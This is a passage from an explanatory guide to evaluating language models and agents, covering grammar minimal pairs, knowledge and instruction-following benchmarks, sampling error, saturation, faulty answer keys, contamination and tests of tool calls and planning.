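| 27 billion | 99.1% | 93.6% | 97.9% |

In English, the 1-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a phone, does about as well as the 27-billion-parameter model. In Icelandic it is far behind. The test has only 47 Icelandic pairs, and the scores of the 4-billion and 27-billion models differ by just one pair, but the drop at 1 billion is much too big to be chance. A large model can also do badly in Icelandic. Aya, a 32-billion-parameter model from another company, got 53%, which is no better than guessing.

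Newer models have the same weakness. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) ran MultiBLiMP on six model families and grouped the languages by how much text they have on the web. The largest Gemma 4 base model scored 98.9% in the seven languages with the most text and 68.6% in the 36 with the least. Small models trained on one language can do better. Jumelet and colleagues compared large multilingual models with Goldfish, a set of such models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text. Goldfish was significantly better than every other model in 14 languages, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was best in two.

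A model can sometimes score well without using grammar. Güven and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which does little more than count sequences of up to five words. It averaged 63%, and multilingual models did better on the pairs it solved (94.5%) than on the rest (87.7%). Running such a simple model first shows how many pairs can be solved just by counting word sequences. Using sentences from treebanks is also risky, because the grammatical version may have been in a model's training data and the altered version almost certainly wasn't.

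### Scoring a base model

Besides comparing likelihoods, an evaluator can test a base model by few-shot completion, which means writing a few questions with their answers, adding a new question and letting the model continue the pattern. Base models are poorly suited to tests that require following an instruction without examples, holding a conversation or keeping to a required format, since a failure may only mean that the model hasn't had post-training.

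Chen and Jumelet measured how much this matters by using the same sentence pairs in two ways. They compared the probabilities of the sentences, and they asked each model to reply with 1 or 2 to show which sentence was correct.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 85.6% | 84.4% |
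| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Llama would appear to have almost no command of grammar if it were tested only with the question. Gemma's score fell by nearly ten points after post-training when measured by probabilities, but by only two when measured with the question. Some of the apparent damage may come from the set-up, because the post-trained models had to score each sentence inside a chat template, where a sentence with no request is unusual. An evaluator who wants to know whether post-training harmed a model's grammar should use both methods.

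Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a question about which safety equipment keeps out mould spores. In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the four answers and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "breathing mask", "rubber gloves" and the other answers. Option-letter scoring requires the model to connect each letter to its answer, which weak base models often can't do. In one of their experiments, all 49 research models performed at chance when scored this way on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Answer-text scoring avoids the letters but favours short answers, so evaluators often divide each answer's score by its length, which can change which answer ranks first.

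A model that generates its answer has to produce a right one rather than rate it above three wrong ones, and a program has to recognise it. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the negative log probability of a correct answer, in bits, into one part for giving any of the listed options at all, one for picking the right option and one for wording it in a particular way. Scoring options by probability ignores the first part, but a model that writes its own answer can fail there, for example by adding a fifth option instead of replying. Generation is the more realistic test for a future agent, but with an early base model it can hide knowledge that the probabilities reveal.

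### When these tests are worth running

Minimal pairs are most clearly useful for low-resource languages. If the bank wants to serve customers in Icelandic, a few hundred good pairs could rule out some models before anyone builds a simulated bank. Passing wouldn't show that the agent can do its job in Icelandic, and to test that, the bank would have to repeat the agent tasks in Icelandic. The bank should also put a short line in Icelandic before each test sentence, saying that an Icelandic sentence follows. In Chen and Jumelet's experiments, this kind of prompt raised the Gemma 4 base model's average from 85.6% to 88.4%. Across models, the gains were largest in languages with little text.

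Small models need the tests too, especially those trained on little data. Popa and colleagues trained models on captions from Romanian children's videos. Increasing the training data from 1 million to 10 million words raised a small GPT-2's score on the handwritten pairs from 65% to 73%, still far below the 96% for native speakers.

Early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can all get indistinguishable scores on hard questions, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, so such questions are of little use for comparing them. Loss on a fixed text changes smoothly and takes very little compute to measure. Minimal pairs are useful early on, but scores on them level off. When Güven and colleagues followed seven small models, each trained on one language, scores stopped rising by the fifth checkpoint in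 every language except Turkish. After that, only a falling loss would show that training was still working.

Developers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing parts of the network, so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The original is available for comparison, so even a small rise in bits per byte is informative. The same check works for other changes that save computing resources. For instance, *zip2zip* merges tokens while the model runs, so that the model has fewer to process. On multilingual web text, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Phi model's score from about 0.91 to 1.00 bits per byte. Comparing loss per token would have been meaningless because the tokens had changed.

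An average like that can hide where the damage is. In Chen and Jumelet's study, the pairs that models started getting wrong after post-training were mostly ones they had previously got right by a small margin, and these losses were more common in languages with little text. Compression may well have the same effect, in which case testing on English text alone would be a poor way to detect the damage.

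Minimal pairs can no longer show which frontier model is better at English. Small differences between top scores may also reflect the test more than the models' ability. BLiMP reports that, on a sample of its pairs, individual people agreed with the official answer in 88.6% of judgements, and a majority agreed on 96.4% of the pairs. A model that scores 99% matches the answer key more closely than people do, but that doesn't mean it knows more English.

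A near-perfect score still makes poor grammar an unlikely reason for failures on later tests, at least for the patterns the pairs cover. The test is also a quick way to find faults in the evaluation setup. If a model that should score 98% gets 80%, the first things to suspect are a wrong chat template, a mismatched tokenizer or a damaged copy of the model, and finding these before a long agent test is much cheaper than finding them afterward. However, the test requires the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide them for text that the customer supplies. The evaluator then has to ask the model which sentence is correct, and a low score may mean that the model didn't follow the instruction.

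## Testing knowledge, reasoning and instruction following without tools

A model that writes flawless Icelandic may know nothing about Iceland, so evaluators need to test knowledge separately from language ability. Tests with one prompt and one response can check what a model knows, how well it reasons and whether it follows instructions. Programs mark most of these tests, so an evaluator can run thousands of questions.

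### Knowledge and hard reasoning

Each question in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, has four options, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the key. One question asks which biotic (living) factor could change how fast a population grows. The options are a volcanic eruption, a melting glacier, the destruction of the ozone layer and a sudden fall in the supply of animal food. Only the food supply involves living things, but *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the key gives the ozone layer, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

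MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, has 12,032 questions with ten options, which reduces the reward for guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among m options, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score about 70% with four options per question and 64% with ten. The fifteen models that Guo and colleagues profiled scored between 84.2% and 91.6%.

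GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model has to pick an energy gap large enough to tell them apart. A state's energy is uncertain by roughly ħ divided by its lifetime, where ħ is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. In the set-up described in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the model reasons step by step and ends with a set phrase containing the letter of its answer, which a program extracts.

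GPQA Diamond consists of the questions in a larger collection that experts got right and most skilled outsiders got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts scored 65% on these questions, but one of GPQA's makers, writing on an NYU site, gives that figure for the whole collection before filtering. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for the Diamond set. Even the 81.3% figure is a poor human baseline, because the makers chose these questions partly because experts had answered them correctly.

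Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This partly explains why GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers the 2,158 questions that need no images, and a language model judges whether each answer matches the key. Scores rose by 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 61.4% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

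### Following instructions and using long inputs

IFEval tests instruction following with 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. According to LabIndex, models became good at those 25 but did badly on kinds they hadn't seen. IFBench therefore uses 58 new kinds in 300 prompts. A prompt might ask for an explanation of compound interest in exactly four sentences, each longer than the one before. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, the model passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. There is a strict check and a loose one that allows extras such as an introductory line, but neither measures the quality of the explanation.

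Grok 4.3 has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, 83.3%, though it isn't among the strongest models on most other tests. One likely reason, reported by Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, is that developers focus on coding and tool use, which rarely improves this kind of instruction following.

MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions throughout a conversation. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy early on and ask for a dessert recipe several messages later. A grader then uses a rubric to check whether the recipe leaves out nuts.

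IFBench and MultiChallenge are both supposed to measure instruction following, but they can rank models very differently. In Guo and colleagues' results, MiniMax M3 had the highest IFBench score of the fifteen models (83.0%) and by far the lowest MultiChallenge score (26.8%). Claude Opus 5 had the lowest IFBench score (63.4%) but got 71.7% on MultiChallenge. Some of these scores come from public sources with different settings, which may explain part of the 45-point gap between the two models on MultiChallenge, but hardly all of it. For the bank's agent, MultiChallenge looks like the more relevant test, because customers seldom ask for sentences of increasing length and often mention something important early in a chat.

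Long-context tests measure how well a model uses a very long input. In MRCR, the input is a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce one particular poem. The score measures how closely its text matches the original. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about long documents. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on both tests among the models Guo and colleagues compared, with 97.7% on MRCR and 74.4% on LongBench v2. Finding a passage is evidently much easier for the best models than reasoning about it.

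### Knowing when an answer is wrong

The bank wants its agent to hand a case to an employee when it is unsure, which only helps if the agent is unsure about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Guo and colleagues tested this by having each model answer a question, then showing it the question and its answer again and asking for the probability that the answer was correct. They scored these estimates by AUROC, which measures how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, with 50% being chance. Averaged over GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC ranged from 65.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 86.2% for Claude Fable 5.

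The GPQA half of this score is unreliable because confidence tests need questions that the model often gets wrong. A model that gets 93% of the 198 questions right gives only about 14 wrong answers to compare with the correct ones, and some of the models answered only 148 questions.

AUROC also depends only on how the estimates are ranked, not on their size. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC, but a bank that sent cases to an employee only when confidence fell below 90% would catch none of the model's mistakes.

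AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, measures whether a model answers or declines when it is uncertain. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, rather than refusals to answer, among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

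This rate divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and declined questions, and is easily misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. A's rate is 50% (10 of 20) and B's is 25% (15 of 60), yet A gives fewer wrong answers. The rate also partly measures a model's propensity to guess, since a model that can recognise its uncertainty may answer anyway. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model *can* decline when uncertain should tell it that wrong answers lose marks.

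### Sampling error

A score on 198 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind, and a different 198 would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much. For a proportion p on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 74% to 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

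The difference between two models' separate averages is more uncertain than either average, because it includes the error in both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two models scoring about 80%, that comes to 4 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can do better. Here are invented results for two models on GPQA Diamond:

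| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 150 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 30 |

A scores 82.8% and B scores 77.8%. The 180 questions on which they had the same result don't favour either model, so the comparison depends on the 18 where they differed. With b questions that only A got right and c that only B got right, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 2.1 points, about half the earlier figure. A's 5-point lead is now 2.4 standard errors. Put another way, if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. The paired comparison is more precise because hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference.

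Running each question several times reduces the noise from random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having few questions. The standard error also doesn't account for systematic faults, such as errors in the answer key.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They use an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

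S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

An index near 1 means the top five are close together. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions become 14. Its five best scores on Vals AI's list run from 95.5% to 93.9%, which gives an index of 0.97 with 14 questions and 0.64, only "moderate", with 198. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. They also found that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly built into the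 index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

For GPQA Diamond the verdict is the same either way, because the gap between first and fifth place is smaller than its standard error. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its combined index in September. This is where the main tests stood in late 2026, using the best scores from Artificial Analysis and Guo and colleagues:

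| Test | Best score | Use for comparing leading models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Over 90% since early 2025 | None, saturated |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | Little, nearly saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.3% | None, saturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 61.4% | Good, apart from its faulty questions |
| IFBench | 83.3% | Good, though the top few are bunched near 83% |
| MultiChallenge | 75.3% | Good |
| MRCR, eight similar passages | 97.7% | Little at the very top, good below it |
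| LongBench v2 | 74.4% | Good |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so the standard error for a model scoring 90% is below 0.3 points, and a one-point gap between two models is probably not due to chance. But if a few per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, that could produce a gap of this size, so a one-point lead is not a good enough reason to choose a model.

A saturated test can still be useful for checking a small or compressed model. GPT-4o Mini scored 44% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's list, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

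### Wrong answer keys

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the written solution, which doesn't count towards the score. One faulty question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asks how often the second model accepts a token if the two models are identical. The acceptance probability is min(1, P_target/P_draft), which is 1 for identical models, so the second model always accepts. The original key gave a rate below 1, because rounding on real chips makes the two probabilities differ slightly.

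After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where the experts had changed the problem or the answer, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The seven models in the main comparison kept the same order, except that the repairs broke a tie. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the reviewers could see leading models' attempts, which could have biased some repairs towards the models' answers.

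Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, which probably happened when HLE was built. Suppose 3% of the submitted questions had a wrong key and the models could answer 70% of the rest. Rejecting every question that a model got "right" would remove most of the sound questions but hardly any with a wrong key, raising the share with a wrong key from 3% to about 9%.

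Checking every key by hand is expensive, so it helps to know where to look. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the fact that better models usually do better on a sound question and worse on one with a wrong key. Their model of the chance that a model's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c the score of a very weak model and d the score of a very strong one. They fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if the second version fits better. Using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions, they found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. However, GPT-5.4 made that judgement by combining the opinions of several strong models,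 so the figure partly measures whether strong models agree with each other.

A simpler warning sign of a faulty question is a wrong answer that most models share. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found 94 that every model missed, with at least eight models choosing the same wrong answer. AI reviewers faulted 59 of these in a two-stage audit. The audit faulted 125 questions in total, and removing them raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed their ranking.

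According to Stanford AI Lab, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, were faulty, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place once researchers had revised them. GSM8K was already saturated, and when models differ by only a point or two, errors in 5% of the questions can decide their ranking.

GPQA was expected to contain some faulty questions. The post on the NYU site suggests treating the rate at which experts agree with the answer key as a ceiling. Above it, a rising score may only mean that models are getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Epoch AI estimates, according to LabIndex, that about 8% of the 198 Diamond questions, or 16 of them, may be invalid. The best model now misses about 7 questions, so if the estimate is right, it matches the key on at least 9 of the invalid ones. Random guessing would match 4 on average.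 Perhaps fewer questions are invalid than Epoch AI estimated, the intended answer is often clear despite the flaw, or the model had seen the answers.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test questions or their answers. It happens easily because people discuss test questions online and publish some in full, as Vals AI does on its page with the one about quantum states. The usual sign is that the model scores higher on published questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

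Agreement with wrong answer keys is another symptom, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer on its own. Land and Bikel looked at six reward models, which developers use to rate other models' replies. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They can't tell whether it had trained on the test data or its developers had tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Some agreement is innocent, as the 38% among its peers shows.

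New questions are the best remedy when models have learned a benchmark. IFBench provided them for IFEval, and models' poor results on the unfamiliar constraints showed that they had partly learned IFEval. IFBench and training examples in the same style are now public, so its scores will probably become less meaningful too.

Evaluators can also keep questions private. In September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40%. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but they studied only four private benchmarks, and a private test can saturate simply because models have improved. The bank is well placed to keep its tests private because it can write 200 questions about its own refund rules and never publish them.

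### Prompt wording and answer format

A model can know the answer and still be marked wrong because of how the evaluator asks the question or scores the answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a scoring program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests showed how much the evaluation method can affect scores.

Strange scores are often a sign of this fault. On Vals AI's list, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.8% on GPQA Diamond using about 13,600 tokens per question, while a much older Mistral Small scored 50.8% using 1,700. The newer model is unlikely to know less science, so it may have run out of tokens before answering, or answered in a format the scoring program didn't recognise.

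Reading twenty of the replies marked wrong will usually settle the matter. The evaluator can reduce the effect by asking each question in more than one way and averaging the results. Vals AI uses one prompt with five worked examples and one with none, and its two published sample prompts list the quantum question's options in different orders. If the score changes by several points between prompts, the evaluator should report that range, because the standard error doesn't include it.

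### Unequal reasoning budgets

Many models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and the score depends on how much they are allowed to write. Vals AI ran several models on GPQA Diamond with this reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Reasoning on | Tokens per question | Reasoning off | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.9% | 10,490 | 79.5% | 1,960 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85.4% | 6,770 | 62.1% | 2,880 |
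| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 76.5% | 6,290 | 81.6% | 6,370 |

The first two models look equal when both use reasoning but are 17 points apart when neither does. Comparing one company's model at full reasoning effort with another's at the default setting could produce almost any ranking.

In the Gemini row, the version with reasoning off used as many tokens as the version with reasoning on and scored higher, so it was presumably working through the problem in its visible answer. Evaluators should therefore record the tokens each model used as well as whether reasoning was on, and compare models either at a similar token budget or at the setting the customer will pay for. Developers seldom use the same set-up for the scores they report, so Epoch AI compares their GPQA scores with its own standardised runs.

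### Choosing questions near the model's level

Questions that all models get right or all get wrong don't help to compare them. Before fitting their curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every text-generating model had given the same answer.

Their formula also shows which questions are most informative. Leaving guessing aside (c = 0, d = 1), the information that one answer gives about a model's ability is

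a² × P(1 − P)

which is greatest when P, the chance of success, is 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as large, so 40 well-chosen questions can reveal as much about a model's ability as 200 easy ones. On four-option questions, where guessing alone gets 25%, the best success rate is a little higher, at about 68%.

The evaluator can give a few hundred varied questions to several models similar to the candidates, then keep those that some models got right and others got wrong. The candidates shouldn't take part in this trial, because keeping the questions that one of them happened to miss would make it look worse than it is. Somebody should also check the answer keys for the hardest remaining questions, since errors are more common there.

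This method works for comparing models but not for showing that a model is ready for a job. If the bank picks only refund questions that its candidates get right half the time, it will learn which candidate is better at refund rules. To estimate how often that candidate would misstate a rule to a customer, the bank needs a random sample of real questions, with the easy ones left in.

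## Testing tool calls and planning separately

To issue a refund, an agent that knows the bank's refund rules must also verify the customer's identity and then call the right tool with the right amount. Component tests can check these skills before anyone builds a simulated bank and runs whole conversations in it.

Testing skills separately gives a result for each one. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a whole task, the evaluator can't see how it would have handled step 4, but a component test can start every model at step 4. The items also take few resources to run and mark. However, component tests leave out whatever happens between steps. The evaluator sets up each situation, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes and seldom has to notice them.

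### Four decisions in one tool call

An agent using tools has to decide whether to call one, which one to pick, how to fill in the parameters and what to do with the result. A single score can mix these four decisions together. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists separate measures for the first three, and the fourth needs one too.

| Decision | How the bank's agent could get it wrong | What to measure |
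|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a tool | It searches a customer's records to answer "What is a PIN?" | How often it rightly calls a tool or rightly doesn't |
| Which tool | It opens a fraud dispute instead of refunding a fee | How often it names the right tool |
| With what arguments | It refunds the fee to her other card | How often every argument is right |
| What to do with the result | The tool returns "awaiting approval" and the agent tells her the money is in her account | How often the next step fits the result |

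An agent that gets each of four decisions right 98% of the time will get all four right in about 92% of cases (0.98⁴), if its errors are independent. A second agent that is perfect on three of them but fills in the wrong arguments 8% of the time will have the same overall success rate. Clearer parameter descriptions might fix most of the second agent's errors but would help the first much less.

The decision whether to use a tool is the easiest one to test badly. *WTU-EVAL* (2024) includes questions that a model should be able to answer unaided, and counts any tool use on them as wrong. This measures habit more than ability, because a model that uses a calculator to add two small numbers still gets the right answer. The When2Call benchmark is closer to what the bank needs. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), the model has to choose between calling a tool, asking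 the user a follow-up question and using no tool.

### Checking a function call

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly tests the choice of tool and arguments. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test in a public collection of evaluations, gives an example. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model also receives a description of a function for binomial probabilities, and the expected answer is

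calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)

The function does the mathematics, so the model only has to match the numbers in the story to the right inputs.

A program can grade a tool call by comparing it with the expected one. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with abstract syntax trees, which break a line of code into its function, its argument names and their values. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), comparing trees rather than text allows differences in argument order and formatting but still requires the correct types. For example, a model fails if it supplies the text "20" where the function needs a number.

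The program can also run the call and compare the results, and the two methods sometimes disagree. Getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls is the same as getting exactly 15 rolls that aren't sixes, so a call with k=15 and p=0.4 returns the same probability, about 0.13%. The program would mark this answer correct if it compared the results, but wrong if it compared the calls.

Mohammadi and colleagues favour running calls because a syntax check alone can miss an invented value. But the function has to be safe to run and give the same answer every time. This rules out the bank's payment system, which isn't safe to run, and a live weather service, whose answers change.

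BFCL has changed so much that a score is hard to interpret without a version number. According to Salesforce, which worked with the Berkeley team on an audio edition, version 2 added functions and prompts from hobbyists and companies, and version 3 added tasks with several turns and steps. Version 4 covers web search, memory and format handling, according to the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, so BFCL is now partly a test of whole agents.

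In 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but struggled with memory, dynamic decisions and long-horizon reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* page covers 4,133 items and lists the benchmark as unsaturated. That label applies to the whole mixture, so the simple calls may no longer separate leading models. They are probably more useful as an early check. Inspect Evals includes only the simple category so that evaluators can find problems with tool calls before moving to more complex tasks.

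### Scoring each step against a reference

T-Eval splits tool use into six skills: following instructions, planning, reasoning about the next step, retrieving the right tool, understanding its parameters and reviewing what it returns. It has 23,305 test cases and averages 5.8 calls per query, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025).

In one item from OpenCompass' *T-Eval* (2023), the model must call an Airbnb search function with the place set to Berlin, and reply with a goal, a function name and arguments in a fixed layout. The instructions already include the function name and the argument, so a model that fails this item has a problem with the format.

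To test planning, T-Eval compares the tools in the model's plan with those in a reference plan. To test reasoning, it scores how closely the model's next call matches the reference at each step of a task. Before each call, it gives the model the reference versions of all earlier steps, even if the model would have done them differently.

*ToLeaP* (2025) reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, when it replied in plain text and in JSON, a structured data format:

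| Skill | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 66.6 | 98.7 |
| Planning | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning about the next step | 55.8 | 47.9 |
| Retrieving the right tool | 93.6 | 62.5 |
| Understanding parameters | 46.5 | 49.5 |

In plain text, the model was good at finding the right tool but poor at filling in its parameters, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. Switching to JSON lowered its retrieval score by 31 points, although the tools were no harder to tell apart, and raised its instruction-following score by 32 points. The bank should therefore test its agent in the format that its harness uses.

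*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that its step-by-step results are consistent with tests that score only the outcome. This agreement is weak evidence that the six skills are the ones that matter, because almost any two tests correlate.

An agent can also lose marks for correct steps that don't match a fixed reference. The bank's agent might look up a customer's transactions and the refund policy in either order. If its order differs from the reference, it loses marks at both steps even though it made no mistake.

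T-Eval makes the comparison between models fair by showing them all the same history before step 4. A shared history doesn't require the evaluator to accept only one next call, so the bank could keep it and list every call that would be reasonable at that point.

### Testing tools that change a stored state

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) deal with the problem in *ToolSandbox* by letting the agent choose its own steps. The agent's tools change the state of a simulated phone, and some work only when the phone is in the right state. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The agent's first attempt produces a connection error, so the agent has to turn the service on and try again.

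Instead of a reference path, the evaluator writes milestones, which are events that must happen. In this task there are four:

1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The phone's database contains the message, with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

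A program gives each turn a similarity from 0 to 1 for each milestone, then finds the matching with the highest average that respects the order. There are also minefields, which are events that must not happen. The final score is

score = average milestone similarity × (1 if the agent avoided every minefield, otherwise 0)

Minefields are mostly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one such task, the agent has a tool for calculating the difference between two times but no way to find out the current time. Calling the tool triggers the minefield, because the agent must have made up one of the times. GPT-4 called the tool and scored zero.

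The published scores are for models from 2024, the best of which was GPT-4o with 73.0, so they don't show how well current models perform. Some of the failures are still instructive. On tasks that depended on the phone's state, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to send several calls at once, even when one had to finish before the next could work. Scoring each call separately could easily miss this problem, since each call may be correct on its own.

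Mistral 7B had the highest score of the 13 models on the impossible tasks (76.8) and one of the lowest on tasks that needed several calls (9.5). It often failed to call a tool when one was needed, and making no call was the correct response to an impossible task. Any test of whether an agent correctly refrains from acting should therefore include similar tasks that require action.

Milestones reduce the unfairness of a fixed reference but don't remove it, because someone still decides which steps are compulsory. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions. Their simulated user, played by GPT-4o, also made mistakes in about 8% of conversations. Whole-task tests such as τ²-Bench avoid part of the problem of choosing compulsory steps by focusing on the final state.

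Human judges can be more flexible. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a decision as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from every path that could still solve the task. Two annotators agreed fairly well on where the first error was (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but each had to read whole trajectories of up to 200 steps.

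### Testing plans in formal domains

A program can accept every valid plan if the evaluator can state the rules of the world exactly. PlanBench, a set of planning problems from Arizona State University, takes this approach. Its best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other. Suppose the orange block is on the blue one and the goal is blue on orange. A valid plan is to take orange off blue, put it on the table, pick up blue and stack it on orange.

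Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which change what is true afterward. The checker goes through the plan one action at a time. If the preconditions hold, it updates the state:

new state = old state − facts the action removes + facts it adds

The plan passes if every action is possible and the final state meets the goal. A plan that starts by picking up the blue block fails because the orange one is on top of it.

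In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems, with one worked example in the prompt, and it solved 34.3%. They then gave the objects and actions misleading names but kept the rules the same. This change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3%. Reasoning models have since become much better at Blocksworld, but renaming is still a good check on any planning score because it shows how much the model depends on having seen similar problems.

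ACPBench, from IBM, splits planning into smaller questions, such as whether an action is possible in a given state, what would be true after it, and whether a proposed plan reaches the goal. These questions help diagnose why a model plans badly, since a model that can't identify which blocks are free to move in a block-stacking problem is unlikely to plan well.

In formal tests, the prompt lists every action and its effects, which makes one part of planning easier. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish finding out what actions exist from putting them in a workable order, and Blocksworld tests only the ordering. The bank could still use the method for its own rules. If a refund requires a confirmed identity and a replacement card requires the old card to be blocked, a short program can check any plan against those conditions and accept every order that meets them.

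### How good a component has to be

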